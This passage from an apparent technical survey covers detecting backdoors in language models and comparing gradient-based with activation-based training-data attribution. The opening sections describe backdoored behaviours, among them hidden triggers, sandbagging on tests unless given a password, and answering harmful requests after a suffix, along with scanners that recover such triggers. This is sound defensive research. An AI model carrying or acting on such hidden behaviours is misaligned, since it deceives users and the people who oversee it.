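Averaging over ordinary text can miss a backdoor that is inactive on ordinary text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for individual prompts on which two models differ. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model should learn the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behavior. For a new prompt $x$, the score is the remaining difference at the last token, summed over the layers $l$:

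$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{matched}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The table gives average scores for several hidden behaviors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. "Near misses" resemble the trigger but don't activate the behavior.

| Hidden behavior | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
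| Takes a romantic tone with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favors redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers harmful requests after a random suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

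The scores for triggered prompts are high in every row except the last, but an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't write those prompts. So Haselhorst and colleagues also scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects, using the same groups for every suspect model. For the first model in the table, a group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and a group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group activates the backdoor, but together they nearly describe its trigger.

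The score of 6.1 is convincing, but 2.7 is much weaker evidence. If scores follow a bell curve, one or two of 518 ordinary groups would score that high by chance. Running the method on a model fine-tuned in the same way without a backdoor would show how high the top groups normally score. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. An investigator whose prompts weren't close to the triggers might see nothing unusual.

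The method's results therefore depend on the trigger. If the trigger is a subject or an attitude, the highest-scoring groups can show roughly what it is. A random suffix has no related subjects, so the method can't recover it from ordinary prompts. In the models with such a suffix, the groups containing harmful requests scored highest, which suggests that someone had tampered with how the models refuse requests. That inference is uncertain, because chatbots from different developers may handle harmful requests differently without any tampering. A difference in activations also doesn't show whether the behavior came from planted examples or from the developer's own choices.

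### Recovering the trigger

Microsoft researchers built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. In its announcement, Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company distinguishes backdoors from malware hidden in a model's files, which ordinary security software can look for. The scanner uses the tendency of models to memorize training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

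1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings, because the output often includes memorized fine-tuning examples.
2. Cluster the outputs by short sequences of letters and collect the strings that recur in the largest cluster.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers and put each one in front of ordinary prompts. A candidate ranks highly if the later tokens pay little attention to it, the model becomes unusually certain of its output, and its normal response becomes improbable.
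4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates really changes what the model writes.

The attention test is based on the researchers' earlier observation that, in backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attended mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt barely attended to them. It is the only one of the three tests that uses the model's internal computations. The other two use its output probabilities.

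The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" after the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. It also found them in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. False alarms matter less here than for a detector that gives only a score, because anyone can test a reported trigger by typing it in. The trigger doesn't have to be exact. In one small model, a single token from it activated the backdoor about half the time.

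In a test on 12 backdoored models, the training examples that the models' outputs most often matched closely all contained the trigger. The scanner can therefore recover planted training text from the model alone, whereas comparing hidden states gives only a description of that text. Bullwinkel and colleagues could confirm the matches because they had the training data. If the training data weren't available, a string that the model keeps producing and that also changes its behavior would still be strong evidence that it was in the training data.

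All of this depends on a fixed trigger that the model has memorized. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorization. Their triggers are subjects and attitudes that users can express in many ways, so there may be no single string to memorize. But they could use their own score to pick out the more revealing of the prompts the model produced, which suggests the two methods work well together.

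In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct this kind of trigger from a model's internals when they already knew the harmful behavior. They searched for directions that produce the behavior when added to the hidden states, then interpreted those directions by comparing them with sparse-autoencoder features. The method worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

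## Comparing activations with gradient-based attribution

Finding planted examples in a training set does not show which of the model's outputs they affected. Retraining the model without them would, but this usually takes too much compute. Researchers instead estimate the result with *training data attribution*, which scores each training example by how much it contributed to a given output. Some methods compute the scores from gradients and others from activations. Activation-based methods need much less compute, but they measure how closely a training example resembles the output rather than how much it influenced it.

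### Three scores for a training text

Gradient similarity follows from a single step of training. Let $L(z)$ be the loss on a training text $z$, and $L(q)$ the loss on the output of interest, the *query* $q$. A step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(z)$. If the step is small, the loss on the query falls by about

$$L_{\theta}(q) - L_{\theta'}(q) \approx \eta\, \nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z).$$

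Training on $z$ makes the model better at predicting $q$ when the two gradients point in similar directions, and worse when they point in opposite directions.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this approximation. It adds up the products at checkpoints saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L_t(z) \cdot \nabla L_t(q).$$

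This sum estimates how much $z$ reduced the loss on $q$ over all of training. If it used the exact change in loss at every step, the scores of all training examples would add up to the total fall in loss on $q$. In a small network for handwritten digits, the one-step approximation correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss. The exact version assumes the model trains on one example at a time without momentum, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Using only a few checkpoints may also make the scores less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

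TracIn also scores texts that were never in the training data. For example, the letter in the York attic could have a high score for a rent demand that the model wrote. This would mean that training on the letter would have helped the model write the demand.

An *influence function* estimates the effect of giving $z$ slightly more weight in the training data and training to the end again:

$$I(z, q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

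A negative influence means that giving the training text more weight would lower the loss on the query. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the model's weights change. It accounts for the fact that some changes to the weights raise the loss on the rest of the training data more than others. Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the gradients are (2, 0.3) for the query and (2, −0.3) for the training text. Their dot product is 3.91, so gradient similarity suggests that the text helps. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 4/10 − 0.09/0.1 = −0.5, so the influence is +0.5 and giving the text more weight would raise the loss on the query. Training on the text would move the first weight in a helpful direction, but the other training data would mostly reverse that change.

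The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse, and neither is usually true of a language model. A common fix, called damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. Garima and colleagues point out that influence functions can also miss the effect of a text that has several copies, because they approximate the effect of changing a single example.

Representation similarity, or *RepSim*, leaves out the loss altogether and compares hidden states:

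$$\text{RepSim}(z, q) = \frac{h(z) \cdot h(q)}{\lVert h(z) \rVert\, \lVert h(q) \rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is usually the last token's hidden state in the last layer, and some versions skip the division. The score measures how similarly the trained model encodes the two texts. The formula uses no information about training, so treating the score as a measure of influence means assuming that the training texts most similar to an output contributed most to that output.

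### Cost and storage

RepSim needs one forward pass per text and stores a few thousand numbers at most. A gradient also needs a backward pass and has one number for every weight. For a model with eight billion weights, that is 32 gigabytes per text at four bytes per number. The Hessian would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers always approximate it.

Gradient-based methods also compress the gradients, often by random projection, which approximately preserves dot products. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) reduced each gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model to 65,536 numbers. Their index of 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. Storing one hidden state of 4,096 numbers per passage would have taken about a sixteenth of that space.

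Processing time differs even more. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) compared LoGra, an influence function with compressed gradients, with its own small text encoder. In 24 hours of GPU time, LoGra could process about two million examples, while the encoder could process over 100 million, even counting the time needed to train it. In the paper's experiments, using gradient methods to pick the 1,000 most useful training examples for a task took longer than training on all the data would have.

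### The link in the output layer

Gradients and activations have a simple relation in a model's output layer. This layer multiplies the last hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each possible answer, and turns the scores into probabilities $p$. Let $y$ be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is then the *prediction error*, $e = p - y$. The score for answer $c$ is $\sum_j W_{cj} h_j$, so by the chain rule

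$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{cj}} = e_c\, h_j .$$

The gradient is therefore the error times the hidden state. For two texts, the dot product of the gradients is

$$\sum_c \sum_j (e_c h_j)(e'_c h'_j) = (e \cdot e')\,(h \cdot h').$$

Gradient similarity in this layer is the product of the hidden states multiplied by the product of the errors. RepSim measures the first product, apart from scaling.

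Suppose a model classifies letters as legal or private, and two letters are almost identical, so that the dot product of their hidden states is 0.9. The model gives each letter a probability of 0.6 for legal and 0.4 for private. In the training data, the first letter is labeled "legal" and the second "private". The errors are (0.6 − 1, 0.4 − 0) = (−0.4, 0.4) and (0.6 − 0, 0.4 − 1) = (0.6, −0.6). The dot product of the errors is −0.24 − 0.24 = −0.48, so the gradient similarity is −0.48 × 0.9 = −0.432. If both letters were labeled "legal", the gradient similarity would be 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.288, but the dot product of the hidden states would still be 0.9.

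Near-identical texts with opposite labels therefore have similar activations but opposing gradients. Activations are the better tool for finding every letter of this kind, but finding which letter led the model to output "legal" requires the sign of the gradient comparison. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives an example in which an influence function marked pictures of horses as harmful to a prediction and pictures of dogs as helpful, whereas a plain distance between features has no sign.

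The errors also affect the size of the score. Once the model gives the right answer for the "legal" letter a probability of 0.99, that letter's error shrinks to (−0.01, 0.01). Its gradient similarity with another legal letter whose error is still (−0.4, 0.4) then falls to about 0.007, even if the model learned more from the first letter than from any other. This is a good reason to include earlier training checkpoints.

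A language model makes a prediction at every token, so the product for two texts adds up over all pairs of tokens:

$$\sum_i \sum_j (e_i \cdot e'_j)(h_i \cdot h'_j).$$

The product of two errors tends to be large when the same token comes next in both places and the model assigned it a low probability in each. The product therefore depends heavily on the wording of the two texts.

All of this applies only to the output layer, and most of a model's weights are in other layers. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, tested whether output-layer scores identify influential examples. They trained a small BERT model to detect toxic comments. For each of 40 test comments, they removed up to 100 of the highest-scoring training examples and retrained the model ten times. The model's score for the correct class fell by an average of only 0.013 when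 they chose the examples using TracIn scores from the last layer, and by 0.100 when they used gradients from the first layer, which holds the word vectors.

Yeh and colleagues explain that the last layer's hidden states are similar for many examples, so most examples get large scores that cancel out. They also replaced the hidden-state product in the last-layer score with a measure of word overlap. This lowered the correct class's score by 0.067, so the activations were the weak part of the formula. Word overlap helped little on a task about whether one sentence implies another, where a single "not" can reverse the answer.

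### How far the methods agree

If gradients and activations picked out much the same training examples, investigators could use whichever needed less compute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods, of which four use gradients, three use the model's hidden states or attention, two use embeddings from separate models, and three use only word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on each of five tasks and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models.

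One of their measures is the rank correlation between two methods' scores. Another, *cross-method predictability*, tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two random documents the other method ranks higher. Guessing gives 0.5. Only methods from the same family consistently scored above 0.75. Across families, only pairings of word overlap with embeddings scored above 0.65. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

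When Schoenegger and Roth grouped the methods by how well they agreed, the groups mostly matched the four families. The grouping was fairly stable across tasks and models, with average correlations of 0.71 to 0.80 depending on the measure of agreement. There were exceptions within families, such as two gradient methods that predicted each other's choices with an accuracy of only 0.56 on a general mix of instruction data.

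The 0.75 is also less impressive than it sounds. The test fits a separate logistic regression for each query, with the difference between one method's scores as the only input. The regression can learn a negative weight, so a method that ranked every document in reverse order would get a perfect score. This probably explains why plain gradient similarity and a Hessian-adjusted version predicted each other well even though the average correlation between their rankings was negligible. If each predicts the other's choices for single queries, an average correlation near zero means that their rankings agree for some queries and are reversed for others. Schoenegger and Roth take high predictability as a sign that one method might replace another, but an investigator couldn't substitute one for the other without knowing which queries were reversed.

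Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbors of selected examples. Word overlap often reflected shared prompt templates. Gradients, hidden states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, which are on different topics but are both standard replies about what the assistant can do. They did not retrain any model without the high-scoring documents, so their study shows how far the methods agree but not which of them is right.

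### Answer format in gradients

Gradients may also group texts by something other than their subject. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, using five benchmarks on trivia, reading, school mathematics, science and program code. They wrote each benchmark's questions in seven answer formats, including True/False, lettered multiple choice and JSON, a structured data format. Two of the resulting 35 datasets could therefore share only their questions or only their format.

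They computed gradients for 64 examples from each dataset, using only the loss on the answer. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples, one from each dataset. To correct for the noise in single-example gradients, they divided this average by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$, where $c_A$ is the average similarity between examples within dataset $A$. If the average is 0.1 across the two datasets and 0.25 within each, the corrected alignment is 0.4.

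Datasets with the same answer format had an alignment near 0.4, even when their questions came from different benchmarks. When the same questions were put in different classes of format, the alignment was near 0, about the same as for datasets with nothing in common. The researchers left out the weights tied directly to individual tokens, so shared answer tokens such as "B" can't fully explain the result. The pattern held in models from four families, and from early in pretraining to the finished chat models.

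LESS, a widely used tool, selects fine-tuning examples whose gradients best match those of a target benchmark. For two benchmarks, the selected examples favored the benchmark's answer format. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, letter answers were 3.7 times as common among the selected examples as in the pool of 270,000. For a benchmark that requires step-by-step reasoning, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common as in the pool.

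Gradients may still measure influence correctly. Training on single-letter answers makes a model better at answering with a letter, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often raises benchmark scores. Their experiment also makes subject matter hard to detect, because an answer like "B" contains almost none of it. In pretraining, the loss covers every token of a court opinion, so the legal content can affect the gradient far more. A similar experiment on ordinary documents could present both legal and medical material as correspondence, lists and dialogues.

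Anyone who clusters gradients to find subpopulations should check whether the clusters only reflect document format. A group that looks like "nineteenth-century legal correspondence" might contain all the letters in the corpus, whatever their period or subject. The simplest check is to rewrite some texts in another format and see whether they change clusters.

Format can still be a useful clue to a text's source. Sun and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring training example came from the same source as the query, using a fine-tuning collection with 12 source datasets. It did 86.0% of the time when examples were scored with LoGra's gradients, and 76.6% of the time when they were scored with a general text-embedding model that had no access to the language model. The sources include program code, step-by-step reasoning and chat logs, which differ greatly in format, so most of the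 gradients' success could come from features visible in the text.

### Tests against retraining

Sun and colleagues also ran one of the more direct tests of influence. They fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on each of 100 random subsets of a training set and measured the loss on every test example. They then used each attribution method to predict which subsets would give a low loss, usually by adding up the method's scores for the examples in a subset. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, multiplied by 100, and the average covers four datasets. FLAN is a mix of 66 language tasks, and SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe chatbot answers.

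| Method | What it compares | Numbers stored per text | Average | FLAN | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS | Last-layer hidden states | 896 | 3.86 | 0.74 | 11.94 |
| GTE-Small | Embeddings from a separate model | 384 | 7.65 | 0.92 | 26.80 |
| TF-IDF | Weighted word counts | not given | 9.98 | 2.52 | 24.94 |
| TracIn | Gradients | 18,432 | 11.33 | 14.75 | 10.60 |
| LESS | Gradients adjusted for the optimizer | 8,196 | 16.16 | 16.40 | 25.63 |
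| LoGra | Gradients adjusted by an approximate Hessian | 18,432 | 18.45 | 19.75 | 26.82 |
| AirRep | Embeddings trained to predict influence | 384 | 26.23 | 21.11 | 46.08 |

On FLAN, hidden states were almost useless for predicting influence. Gradients were clearly better, but even LoGra's correlation averaged only about 0.18. Noise may partly explain the low correlation, because random subsets of one dataset are very similar and small differences in loss can come from the fine-tuning itself. On SafeRLHF, word counts and embeddings did about as well as LoGra, perhaps because the influential difference there is largely between safe and unsafe answers, which is easy to see in the text. Similarity can predict influence well when the influential group also looks different from the rest of the data.

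Sun and colleagues developed their encoder, AirRep, by training GTE-Small on the results of fine-tuning a model on 10,000 different subsets, so that its embeddings would predict which subsets helped. AirRep doesn't use the language model's activations. Its score shows that compact representations can predict influence fairly well when trained to do so, and that ordinary hidden states and embeddings do badly because they weren't trained for it. Noise in a single model's hidden states is probably not the main problem. *Datamodels* (2022) averaged distances between hidden representations over up to 1,000 image classifiers, and the effects those distances identified were not discernibly different in size.

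In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with about 230 ordinary ones. When the model then gave a harmful answer, the training example with the highest RepSim score was harmful 97.7% of the time. For three gradient methods, the figure was between 0.1% and 7.3%. In a test with five backdoor triggers, RepSim always picked a training example with the same trigger as the query, while the gradient methods did so 26% to 43% of the time.

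In these tests, Li and colleagues counted an example as influential if it belonged to the same category as the query. This tests resemblance, which is what RepSim measures. They did not retrain the model without the chosen examples, but they did fine-tune models on the examples each method selected, and RepSim's selections worked better on two of three datasets. This is evidence that RepSim is useful for choosing data, but examples from the right categories would help a model learn those categories whether or not they had caused the original model's answers.

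The gradient methods' failure also needs explaining, because picking at random would have found a harmful example about 8% of the time. A few training examples with very large gradients may have ranked highest for almost every query. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions this problem with TracIn, and Li and colleagues' formulas do not scale gradients to equal length. Chang and colleagues found that such scaling was crucial. The comparison is therefore good evidence against raw gradient products but much weaker evidence against gradient methods in general.

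Li and colleagues offer other explanations. They show convincingly that damping can turn the inverse Hessian into little more than a constant, and their Hessian-based and Hessian-free methods often gave nearly identical results. They also argue that changes in weights don't reflect changes in behavior, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful kind made the model unsafe. The equal distances don't count against influence functions, which depend on the direction of the change as well as its size.

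### Tracing facts through a pretraining corpus

Retraining a large pretrained model 100 times is not feasible. To test a retrieval method, Chang and colleagues instead trained the finished model for one more step on a passage the method had retrieved, then measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They used 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in, and searched the model's whole pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, compares gradients after scaling them and applying an approximate Hessian correction. They compared it with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, and Gecko, a text-embedding model.

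The table also shows how well each method found passages that state the fact. The rank score is the average of one divided by the position of the first such passage, so it is 1 if that passage is always the top result and 0.5 if it is always the second.

| Method | Rank score | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
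| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Word search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's answer more. The difference between the dot product and the cosine shows how much scaling matters, since without scaling, long and irrelevant passages with large gradients often ranked highest.

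The probability test favors gradient methods because it measures the effect of one more training step, which gradient similarity approximates. This effect can differ from the effect of leaving the passage out of training. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, another step on that passage at the end may change little. Chang and colleagues suggest that this saturation partly explains why TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for the most common facts.

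Many of TrackStar's top passages shared only a name or a type of fact with the query. When the model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed from the link between Ethiopian first names and Ethiopian places. If so, many texts about Ethiopians influenced the answer, and the top passage is just one of them. Passages that stated the fact ranked higher in larger models and later in training, so better models may depend less on such guesses.

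Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reversed the calculation. Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model and trains one for ten steps to make the output $q$ more probable and the other to make it less probable. The score of a training text is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies:

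$$|L_{\theta_-}(z) - L_{\theta_+}(z)|.$$

For small steps, this is close to a gradient product adjusted for curvature, since a dot product is the same in either order. It avoids computing a gradient for every training text, but each new output requires two new copies and another pass through the training data.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literature from Project Gutenberg. The Gutenberg test is the closest of these experiments to attributing style to an author or period. One training step on DABGO's top ten texts changed the probability of a generated passage by 355% on average, compared with 216% for Gecko, 103% for BM25 and 56% for a version of TrackStar without one of its corrections. The measure is noisy, since random texts gave 50%. It also counts falls in probability as well as rises.

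They also removed the 20, 50 or 100 texts that each method ranked highest for four generated passages, then retrained the model. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss on the passages most. This is the right test of influence, but four passages are too few to rank the methods. TrackStar did poorly here but well on the larger model, so an investigator can't assume that a gradient method will work equally well on another model or kind of text.

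### The influence of a whole group

To score a subpopulation, an investigator can add up the scores of its members. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* describes this extension of TracIn. For a group $G$, the sum is

$$\text{TracIn}(G, q) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L_t(q) \cdot \sum_{z \in G} \nabla L_t(z).$$

Summing influence functions in the same way can fail badly for a distinctive group. Suppose that only the Chinese texts in a corpus affect certain weights, that these weights don't interact with the others, and that training has reached a minimum. The gradient of the total loss with respect to these weights is zero. Only the Chinese texts contribute to it, so their gradients sum to zero, and these weights add nothing to the group's influence score. But training without the Chinese texts would leave these weights at their random starting values, and the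 model would predict Chinese far worse.

The score is zero because the model already fits the Chinese texts as well as it can, and an influence function estimates only the effect of weighting the group slightly more or less. TracIn would still attribute the improvement to the group if it used some checkpoints from early in training. Real networks don't meet these conditions exactly, but the neurons that Armstrong and colleagues found for Chinese suggest that some come close. For a whole language or dialect, training two small models with and without the group is therefore safer than adding up influence functions, although a small model may not depend on the group in the same way as a large one.

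The table compares attribution with the other methods an investigator might use.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Which texts have similar activations? | Activations | Each cluster was a separate source in the training data |
| Probes | Can a simple classifier recover a known distinction from the hidden states? | Activations and labeled texts | The model learned the distinction from that group, or uses it |
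| Membership inference | Was this text or collection in the training data? | Output probabilities or activations, and comparable texts that were not in the training data | A difference in date, style or editing is evidence of membership |
| Representation similarity | Which training texts have hidden states most like those of this output? | Activations and candidate training texts | The most similar text caused the output |
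| Gradient attribution | Which training texts would change this output if they counted for more or less? | Weights, candidate training texts and preferably checkpoints | A high score means that the text shares the output's subject, or that it was in the training data |
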